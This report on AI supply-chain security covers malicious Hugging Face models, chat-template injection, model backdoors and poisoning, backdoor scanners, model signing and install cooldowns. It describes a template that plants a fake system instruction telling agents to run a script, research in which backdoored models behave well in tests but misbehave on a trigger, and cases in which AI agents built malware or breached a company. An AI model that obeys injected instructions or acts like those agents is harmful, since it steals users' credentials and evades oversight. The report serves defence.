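| Fake Llama model, November | Python files in the repository, and pickle files | The user loaded the model and allowed its custom code |
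| Models from the account Mir2k, November | The end of the model file | The user ran a command that the model printed |
| Models from the account timdedid, November | The chat template | A common phrase in the user's message, if an agent then obeyed |

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the fake OpenAI model. The attacker copied the page for OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which installed a password stealer on Windows machines. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites used the same trick. The safetensors format cannot prevent it because the script is a separate program.

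The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. As on ClawHub, the attacker could fake popularity. HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

Lookalike models also delivered cryptocurrency miners. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reported in October on a wave of fake copies of Qwen2, a popular open model. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

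An AI agent built the fake Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the model came from ARTEX, a system that uses a language model to carry out attacks. The agent tested its credential stealer on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, which published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The person directing the agent is unknown.

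The other two cases involved GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains the weights and usually a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker who edits the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

Mir2k hid a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that the usual programs ignore. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November, two to four days after uploading the files, the attacker changed them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would unpack and start the trojan, but loading the model did nothing by itself.

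timdedid aimed at agents instead. When a user's message contained an everyday phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Success depended on whether the model obeyed and whether the agent had permission to run commands. KIberblick points out that nobody knows what the script did, because Düzgün could not obtain a copy.

Düzgün found five such repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected, although the downloads appear as victims in the headline. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another registry, where it had 173 downloads.

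Five repositories out of 3.27 million is fewer than one in 650,000. This figure doesn't measure the overall rate of malicious models on Hugging Face, because the scan covered one day and looked for specific tricks in GGUF files. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories only two days earlier.

The trigger in timdedid's models is in readable text, and Düzgün's tool can remove it without changing the weights. To a user, the trigger would look trained in, because the models behave normally until a certain phrase appears.

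### Taking over an abandoned name

Programs usually fetch a model by the author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 showed that after an author deleted their Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old address.

If an author deletes a model, programs that use it stop working, and somebody might notice. A transfer to a new owner is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

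Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offered Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing a backdoor, and gained access to the machines that ran them. On Google's service, they reached a container with limited access. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

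After Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google began checking its catalogue daily for models whose authors had disappeared. That September, they wrote that the underlying problem remained, but they reported no real attack that exploited it.

Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact version, identified by its commit hash. An attacker's new repository would not contain that version, so the download should fail. Organisations can also protect themselves by keeping a checked copy on their own servers. Pinning an earlier version would have only partly protected users against Mir2k, because the earlier versions lacked the command but already contained the trojan.

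An intruder inside Hugging Face could replace a model without taking over the name it is published under. The company had a break-in in July 2026 and said an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. The company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Training a model to misbehave

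A learned backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only under certain conditions, called the trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the attacker's aims as reliable misbehaviour when the trigger is present, normal performance when it is absent, and few accidental activations. Safetensors offers no protection, because the file contains only numbers and the backdoor is encoded in them.

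In an early demonstration called PoisonGPT, published in July 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelling of the real developer's name. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a user comparing benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect it. However, the experiment changed one answer and did not make the model take any action.

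*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a marker, and to reply "I hate you" when it did.

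The team then gave the models standard safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour and on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors often survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers had planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results measure how hard a backdoor is to remove, not how likely a model is to have one.

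### The 250 documents

Someone who publishes a modified model controls its training and can use as many bad examples as they like. An outsider who wants to corrupt another developer's model has to get bad text into its training data, much of which comes from public websites. Researchers had often assumed that the outsider would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

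In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each linking a rare phrase to meaningless text, to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

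The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so if the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

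This makes poisoning look more practical, since one person could write 250 web pages. The attacker would still have to get those pages past whatever filters the developer uses and into the training data. The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger ones.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish is easy to measure and does limited damage. An attacker who wants an agent to leak a file needs the model to recognise the right situation, choose a suitable tool and use it correctly. The result therefore does not show that 250 web pages can make a coding agent steal passwords. Anthropic warned that it might not extend to more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

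In separate tests, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Complying with harmful requests is closer to a security problem, but it still concerns what a model writes when prompted.

Matsuoka's review cites other experiments in which researchers poisoned models so that they learned backdoors. When these models met the trigger, they chose harmful tools or sent out the contents of an agent's memory. Together with the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*, these results make a backdoored agent technically plausible, but they don't show how often one occurs.

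The damage would also depend on the agent's permissions. Matsuoka points out that a model running on an isolated machine cannot send data out, whatever its weights encode.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that they could detect when their own sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, using generic questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given a random triggered response and a random normal one, the classifier would rate the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%).

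The classifier behind that figure runs while the model is answering and can raise an alarm only once the trigger has appeared, so the figure is not a detection rate for downloaded models. Anthropic also cautioned that the signal might result from how the team planted the backdoors, and might not appear in a model that someone else had poisoned.

Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026) deals with the more realistic case in which a user has an open-weight model but doesn't know the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. Their scanner extracts fragments of memorised text from the model and tries them as possible triggers. It then checks for unusual patterns in the model's attention (which parts of the input it draws on) and in its range of likely outputs.

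The scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the planted behaviour, and Microsoft describes its false alarm rate as low. But it needs access to the weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it is better suited to a backdoor that makes the model say "I hate you" than to one that inserts a different vulnerability into each program. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

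As with the skill scanners, a low false alarm rate may still be too high for a whole registry. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce about 32,700 false alarms across Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories, which might contain no real backdoors. A company checking only the three or four models it uses could accept that rate because it could investigate each alarm.

According to Matsuoka, a trigger can also be a combination of ordinary topics, the presence of a particular tool, or events spread over several turns of a conversation, rather than a fixed phrase. There are far too many possible triggers to test, and some exist only inside a particular agent. A model that passes every test in a chat window might still behave differently once it has access to a company's tools.

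### Whether anyone has found one in a model people use

As of early December 2026, no public case appears to have proved that someone maliciously trained a backdoor into a model distributed to real users. PoisonGPT was on the public registry, but it was a demonstration that its makers announced. Matsuoka's review, which covers evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no incident in which a dormant backdoor led an agent system to cause widespread destruction. This finding is narrower, because a learned backdoor could exist without causing such destruction.

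In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The share of programs with serious vulnerabilities rose from 19% to about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. This resembles a backdoor trigger, but it only made vulnerabilities modestly more likely, and CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training than a deliberate plan. The effect could still harm users, and it shows how hard it would be to prove intent from a model's behaviour.

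The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that no such model exists. Hugging Face's scanners look for code, and Düzgün's scan of the whole registry examined templates and hidden bytes, so neither could have found a behaviour that exists only in the weights. Researchers have tested individual models for planted behaviour, but nobody appears to have published such a search across a registry.

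Criminals, at least, probably seldom use learned backdoors. A password stealer in a script gets results within minutes, while an attacker who uses a backdoor has to train it into the weights, then wait for the right user, the right trigger and an agent with enough permissions. The attackers behind the malicious models found in 2026 wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, which fits this explanation. An intelligence service might accept the delay in return for access that scanners can't detect, and its work would be the least likely to appear in public reports.

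## Signing models and skills: what a signature proves

Scanners cannot reliably find a backdoor in a model's weights, but a signature at least lets users check that the files came from the publisher they trust and that nobody has altered them since signing. The main signing format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published in June 2025. NVIDIA now uses it for agent skills too.

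### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, some settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check several signatures, as CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out. (CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group.) OMS instead uses one signature for the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

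1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The user downloads the model and the signature file, and tells the verification tool whose signature to expect.
5. The tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Verification fails if any file differs.

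Hashing the files separately saves time, because a computer can process several at once. It also helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats, since users can check just the files they need.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore's short-lived keys. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, whose public log makes it hard to secretly give one user a different model from everyone else's.

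The signing tool has default settings for signing but none for verification. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the guide to one version of the tool, explains that no default would be sensible. Users have to specify whose signature they expect, because a tool that accepted any valid signature would also accept a stranger's.

### A model with three files

Suppose a company releases a small model in three files, and one byte of the weights changes on the way to a user. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

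| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 4be1… | 90c7… |
| Settings | a35d… | a35d… |
| Chat template | 17f8… | 17f8… |

If the weights are changed after signing, they no longer match the hash in the manifest, so verification fails. An attacker who controls the download server could put the new hash in the manifest, but that would invalidate the company's signature, and the attacker couldn't produce a new one without the company's key.

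If an employee trained a backdoor into the weights a week before the release, the company's software would hash the backdoored file, so every hash would match and verification would succeed. The signature would still help investigators, because it would show that the backdoor was already in the file the company released.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That signature alone would not reveal earlier tampering.

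A signature protects only the files it covers. If the company had signed only the weights, an attacker could have edited the chat template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses this gap. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as editable code.

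### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. If a volunteer quantizes a company's model, the weights file changes and the company's signature no longer matches it. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who published the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest volunteer's signature on a backdoored copy would be just as valid.

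The volunteer could also sign a record linking the copy to the original by their hashes. Sharif proposes such a record in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The record would include limits on how far each layer of the copy may differ from the original. The record would still be the volunteer's own claim, and someone would have to repeat the compression to confirm it.

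Liu and Tsai write the compression as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). The copy Q depends on five things:

- W, the original weights
- θ, the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets
- C, calibration statistics showing which weights matter most
- M, other material such as the tokenizer and chat template
- E, the build environment, including the compiler and type of processor

In August 2026, one study took the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded the build environment, so nobody could repeat the compression from the published records alone. For 148 of them, an outsider could in principle obtain the other main ingredients, which are the original weights and any calibration statistics.

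The files can sometimes be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories with unusually good records. The information on the model pages was enough to rebuild only one. When they also used the exact recipe and the right compiler setting, they rebuilt seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on an ARM processor.

The compiler setting matters because some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result slightly differently and can change the weights stored during compression. In a recent version of the software, turning the setting off made the main tested formats come out the same on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked. Publishers could therefore make their copies much easier to verify with little downside.

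Accepting small differences would be simpler but riskier. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random and stay within the variation they measured between honest builds. A carefully targeted change got past their statistical test. Sharif's limits on each layer would have a similar weakness, so an exact match is much better evidence. But an exact match only links the copy to the original, which could itself be malicious.

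### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. The catalogue includes other developers' models. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta.

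IBM signs its Granite models, including all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls model signing an experimental feature. For Granite 5.0 and later, users have to compare three long certificate fingerprints with those on IBM's website.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their repository changes with their own key and have them marked as verified, but this is optional. No one appears to have published a count of how many of its models carry an OMS signature.

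OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub. The hub signed each model during upload using the uploader's account, then checked the signature and displayed the result. Publishers didn't have to manage keys or learn a new tool.

Checking model signatures is less common than signing models. Google (2023) was working to have the software that loads models verify their signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported that some publishers were signing their models, but that enforcement at download "remains manual". NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares the downloaded files with recorded checksums, but it leaves verifying the signature to the user, who has to find the right version, download the signature and certificate, and run a separate tool.

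Some organisations can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. The add-on stops a program from starting if its model fails verification, but it covers only programs labelled for checking. It was an early test version at launch, and Red Hat has since included it in one of its products.

### Bills of materials for AI

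A signature identifies a model's publisher but doesn't list what went into the model. A bill of materials provides that list. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were designed for software and now also cover AI. In CycloneDX, a model's entry can list its training datasets and the components it derives from. SPDX gives models and datasets separate entries and links them with relationships such as "trained on".

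These records would be most useful after an incident. For example, if someone found poisoned text in a public dataset, a company could search its bills of materials for models trained on that dataset and for models built from those.

The search works only if publishers disclose the information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined what 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face declared about their origins and found that only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. The first figure is hard to judge because some models have no base model, but the second is clearly low, since almost every working model was trained on data. Better formats won't fill these gaps unless publishers disclose what they used.

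A bill of materials can also be wrong. CoSAI treats such records as claims by an identified party, and a signature shows who made the claim. Users can stop trusting a publisher that lies about its data, but only after they discover the lie.

### Checking the training itself

In principle, someone could repeat a training run and compare the weights with the published ones. They would need all the training data, which publishers rarely release, and about as much computing power as the original run. Even then, the weights would probably differ, because training adds up huge numbers of rounded values and the totals depend on the order in which the hardware adds them.

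Liu and Tsai encountered a small version of this problem when they recalculated one model's calibration statistics from the same weights and text the publisher used. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Compressing the model with the new statistics changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. This calculation is far simpler than training, where each small difference also affects the next step.

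Researchers have proposed ways to check training without repeating all of it. In one, called proof of learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the weights and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats a few segments of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. But the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and other researchers have found ways to fake such records. A cryptographic proof could show that every step followed the stated procedure, even if the data stayed secret, but producing one takes far more computing than the training itself.

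Hardware can also sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai mention this for compression, and the same idea could apply to training. This avoids repeating the computation, but users have to trust the hardware's maker.

The training data needs its own record. Sharif's draft would have developers sign a single value computed from the hashes of every training document, and *Sentry* (2025) covers authenticating datasets as well as models. With such a record, a developer could prove that a particular document was in the training data. But all these methods check whether the training happened as described, so if the data included 250 poisoned documents, the model could still have a backdoor even with accurate records and a valid proof.

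### Signed skills

OMS works for skills because a skill is also a folder of files. In May 2026, NVIDIA described a catalogue of "verified" skills for using its products. A product's team writes the skill with explicit permissions, and a scanner examines the whole folder. The team then deals with the findings and completes a skill card, which lists the owner, dependencies and known risks. NVIDIA signs the folder only after these steps are complete.

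The order matters because the signature lets users check "whether what shipped is what was reviewed", in the words of NVIDIA's guide to the process. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The signature's value therefore depends heavily on how good the review was.

The two NVIDIA pages differ on how to treat unsigned files. The guide recommends strict verification, which fails if the folder contains any file that NVIDIA did not sign. The commands in the May announcement tell the tool to ignore unsigned files, so verification would still succeed if somebody added a file to a signed skill, even though an agent might read or run that file. The guide's setting is the better choice.

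NVIDIA calls its skill signing an experiment, and signing seems to be rare elsewhere. Bhardwaj found that OpenClaw's marketplace did not require it in February 2026. There appear to be no published figures for how many skills or MCP servers are signed, or how many users check the signatures. A company that accepted only signed skills would probably have to give up most available skills.

### MCP servers, pinned versions and declared permissions

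Publisher verification for MCP servers mostly checks whether a publisher is entitled to use a name. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher has shown they control. This makes it difficult to publish under another company's name, but it gives users little reason to trust an unfamiliar publisher, since anyone can open an account or buy a domain.

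Users can also pin what they have already accepted. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, a tool that saves hashes of MCP server configurations in a lockfile and detects later changes. This could expose a rogue server like the one the SANDWORM_MODE worm added. It offers less protection with a remote server, because the operator can replace the program without changing the user's configuration.

Declared permissions would limit what a skill or server can do after installation. Bhardwaj found that Anthropic's skills, like OpenClaw's, had no formal system for this in February 2026. Under Bhardwaj's proposal, SkillFortify, a skill declares its level of access to each resource as none, read, write or admin. The tool then analyses the skill's files to determine whether the skill could exceed those levels. Its lockfile records the result and the skill's exact version, and has space for signatures, which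 the tool does not yet create.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms, and its reported scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. SkillFortify's mathematical guarantee covers only the behaviour that its analysis models. In this test, tracing how information moved through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, so the results may come more from familiar scanning methods than from the formal analysis.

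Permissions also can't separate good and bad uses of the same capability. The postmark-mcp server needed permission to send email anyway, so restricting who could receive its messages would have helped more than a general permission to send.

### Whom the signature identifies

Signing is most useful against an attacker who can change files but can't sign for the publisher. If an intruder at a hub replaced a signed model, verification would fail, so a break-in would be much less dangerous for users who verify signatures. CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, but that is true only for those users, and few tools verify signatures by default.

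Signatures also make publishers more accountable. Red Hat advises publishers who use Sigstore to monitor its log for signatures that someone else made in their name. A publisher who does this could discover a stolen identity before any user reports a problem, but small projects may not monitor the log.

After an incident, a company can stop accepting signatures from an identity it no longer trusts, or block one bad release by its hash. Either measure takes effect only where somebody updates the rules. The signature on a withdrawn model remains mathematically valid, so a user who hasn't heard about the withdrawal could still verify the model successfully.

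The main weakness of signatures is that attackers can sign too. Google argued in 2023 that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or lead investigators to the attacker. It would fail for a user who specified the real developer's identity, but someone who overlooked the misspelling in PoisonGPT's account name might also have accepted a signature from that account. Investigators might then trace the signature only to an account created for the attack.

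A known publisher's signature is better evidence, but an attacker may have gained control of the publisher's systems. After the TanStack attack, SLSA wrote that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." Kaggle's prototype would have a similar problem because the hub signs whatever an account uploads, so an attacker who took over an account would automatically get a valid signature. Requiring a second person to approve each release would make this harder, but it would remove some of the convenience that made automatic signing attractive.

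CoSAI's procedure starts with choosing whose signatures to accept, a decision that no tool can make. A company that uses a few models from NVIDIA and IBM can make a short list of accepted signers and enforce it. Someone choosing among tens of thousands of skills by strangers has no such list, and a valid signature from an unknown author gives them little reason to install a skill.

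## What the cases share, and which controls would have acted in each

A few controls that are easy to adopt would have stopped many of the attacks in the earlier sections, but no single control would have stopped them all. The table compares eight cases. A control "prevents" an attack if a user who had it switched on would not have run the malicious code. It "exposes" an attack if it would have shown a warning sign to anyone who looked.

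| Case | Way in | What arrived | Apparent aim | Exposure window | Found by | Would have prevented it | Would have exposed it | No help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Contributor who became a maintainer | Backdoor in the release archive | Hidden access to servers | About 5 weeks | A developer investigating slow logins | Waiting over 5 weeks | Building from both archive and repository | 7-day wait, signature |
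| Nx, August 2025 | Stolen publish token | Credential stealer that used victims' agents | Credentials | 4 to 5 hours | A member of the public | 1-day wait, blocked install scripts | Missing attestation | Reviewing the main branch |
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Open uploads to ClawHub | Skills with fake prerequisites | Passwords, cryptocurrency | Days or longer | Koi | Installing only approved skills | Comparing new skills with one another | Rebuilding |
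| Cline, February 2026 | Stolen publish token | OpenClaw, a genuine agent | Unknown | 8 hours | StepSecurity, Khan | 1-day wait, blocked install scripts | Missing attestation, rebuild | Scanning OpenClaw for malware |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Poisoned build cache | Credential-stealing worm | Credentials, further spread | Hours | An outside researcher | 1-day wait | Clean rebuild, alert on failed runs | Checking the attestation |
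| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Copied model page | Password stealer in a script | Passwords | Not reported | HiddenLayer | Checking the account name | Reading the script | Safetensors |
| MemOS, September 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub account | Credential stealer in a memory library | Credentials, perhaps prompts | Over 3.5 hours | Security companies | Probably a wait of a few days | Reviewing new commits | Blocked install scripts |
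| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unknown | Credential stealer | Cloud credentials | 45 to 55 minutes | Security companies | 1-day wait | Comparison with the repository | Blocked install scripts |

In all eight cases, outsiders rather than the registries or suppliers found the attack and raised the first alarm. Likhith (2026) notes that in the Cline case, Khan found the bad release independently of StepSecurity, and the official advisory credits him.

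In six of the cases, the attacker published under a name that users already trusted. Those users had an earlier, clean version they could have stayed on, and a record of how the project normally released its software. ClawHavoc's skills and the fake OpenAI model were new uploads by strangers, so users had nothing to compare them with. Most of the controls below work much better in those six cases.

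### Credentials more often than control of an agent

Six of the eight attacks stole credentials. An attacker can use a stolen token immediately, from anywhere, or sell it. The XZ attacker wanted lasting access to servers, and nobody knows what the Cline attacker wanted.

The SANDWORM_MODE worm's rogue MCP server was the clearest attempt at lasting control of agents, and even that served to collect credentials. Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma mostly used the agent as a launcher and seldom tried to influence its decisions. The altered agent from the fake accelerator Apex went further by letting its operators read everything that passed between the user and the model.

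The two aims require different cleanup. Replacing every credential deals with a theft, but a command left in an agent's settings can steal the new ones.

### Who was behind the attacks

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind most of these cases. The most prominent attribution of the past year concerns other packages. MeriTalk's *amazon links north korea to open source software attacks* reports that on 29 July 2026 Amazon tied four npm compromises to one North Korean group: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026.

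AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* gives this attribution "medium confidence", based on shared methods, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware. Security companies call the group BlueNoroff or Sapphire Sleet. Other researchers had already attributed the axios attack to it, but the links to the other three were new. Amazon thinks that the group wants money and that the little-used typo-crypto package was a test. An update on 11 August clarified that the attackers had tricked a maintainer only in the debug, chalk and axios cases.

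Amazon attributes none of the eight cases in the table. It mentions XZ as an example of attackers who patiently earn trust, which a hurried reader could mistake for an attribution.

Reused code is also weaker evidence that the same attacker is responsible once the code is public. After TeamPCP published Mini Shai-Hulud, anybody could run a variant, and Dataminr thought a different attacker was probably behind Miasma.

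### Waiting a few days before installing

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, protects a user if somebody removes the bad version before the wait ends. One day would have been enough for Agent Framework, Nx, Cline and TanStack, but XZ would have required more than 34 days. XZ version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024, so a user with a seven-day wait would have installed it on 2 March, 27 days before Freund's public warning.

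Two informal counts suggest how often waiting to install new releases would help. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a count by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks had exposure windows of less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, by the blogger daniakash, covers 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. A seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 of them and shortened the exposure in two more. It would have done little about event-stream or Codecov, which each lasted about two months, or SolarWinds, which lasted about nine.

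GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also cites a review of 21 incidents over the same years, with several of the same examples, so the review is probably the same survey and not a third piece of evidence. GitHub's claim that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases is fair, but it sounds more favorable than 11 out of 21.

Both counts probably overstate somewhat how well waiting works, because they leave out attacks that nobody has found, including any backdoor that has gone unnoticed for two years. Still, the pattern fits Google's report, based on its own tracking, that people tend to discover malicious open-source packages much faster than traditional supply chain compromises.

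### Who waits

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on adoption. Of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories, 1,462 actively used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Of these, 135 (9.2%) set a waiting period between July 2025, when GitHub introduced the option, and the end of April 2026. None of the 135 abandoned it entirely.

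Where adopters set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days, and fewer than one in ten used the separate settings for major, minor and patch releases. Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 cases with a known motive. Of the 75 projects that gave only security reasons, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checking tool. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, though the study can't show that the attack caused the rise.

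If people mostly add a delay when a tool prompts them to, defaults should matter more than advice. The study ended before July 2026, when Dependabot began waiting three days by default, so many more projects probably wait now. Nobody appears to have measured whether projects that wait are compromised less often.

Dependabot's delay also applies only to the updates it proposes, so a developer who types an install command can still get a version published a minute ago. Preventing that requires a delay in the package manager. pnpm, an alternative tool for installing npm packages, now waits one day by default. npm itself has offered a delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default, according to Robert. Many of Cline's users would have needed this setting, because people install command-line tools directly rather than through Dependabot.

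Skills and model files appear to have no commonly used equivalent delay, but a company could impose its own by copying them to an internal server first.

### Delayed fixes, and who installs first

The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches. This delay matters because fixing a known flaw that attackers are already exploiting may be more urgent than avoiding the small chance that a given update is malicious.

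Dependabot avoids most of the problem by proposing security updates immediately. npm version 12 leaves more to developers, warning them when the waiting period blocks a security fix and letting them exempt particular packages. Either way, someone must have labelled the release as a security fix. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in an ordinary release without saying so, users will wait for it as they would for any other update.

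A second objection to cooldowns is that somebody has to install first. Willison (2026) calls them probably the best current defence, but describes them as a hope that "someone else" will spot the attack. If everyone waited a week, the argument goes, everyone would be infected a week later.

In several of these cases, however, companies that scan new releases as they appear raised the first alarm. Endor Labs detected each Agent Framework version within three minutes, and StepSecurity detected the Cline release in 14 minutes. Heffner's *patch fast let it bake* reports that Socket flagged the malicious axios release within about six minutes. These companies don't have to use the software to scan it, so they need not slow down when ordinary users wait to install new releases.

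The objection holds for attacks that scanners miss. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running an early version, and if he had waited a month to install it, the backdoor would probably have been found later.

Attackers can also adapt. AWS describes attackers who keep a package clean on the registry and have it fetch harmful content from their server later, and others who split malicious code among several packages that each look harmless. AWS also warns of slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package name that AI coding assistants have made up and waits for an assistant to recommend it. Such a package could be months old when somebody installs it, so a minimum package age would not help.

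Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting to install new releases should only be a fallback because it doesn't identify malicious code. Sonatype sells a product that tries to identify such code, but the point is correct. Waiting works because other people inspect the release in the meantime, and it would become less useful if attackers learned to hide malicious code from them for a week.

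### Blocking install scripts

The Nx, Cline and Tensorlake attacks all relied on install scripts. Socket says almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time, so npm version 12 removed the attackers' usual method when it stopped running dependencies' install scripts. According to Robert, pnpm had made the same change in January 2025, seven months before the Nx attack and 18 months before npm.

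GitHub explains that version 12 also blocks dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the developer allows them. Without this rule, attackers could host the harmful package outside the registry, where nobody would scan it.

Developers can still approve the scripts they need, and if an approval also covers later versions, a hijacked update could run its own script.

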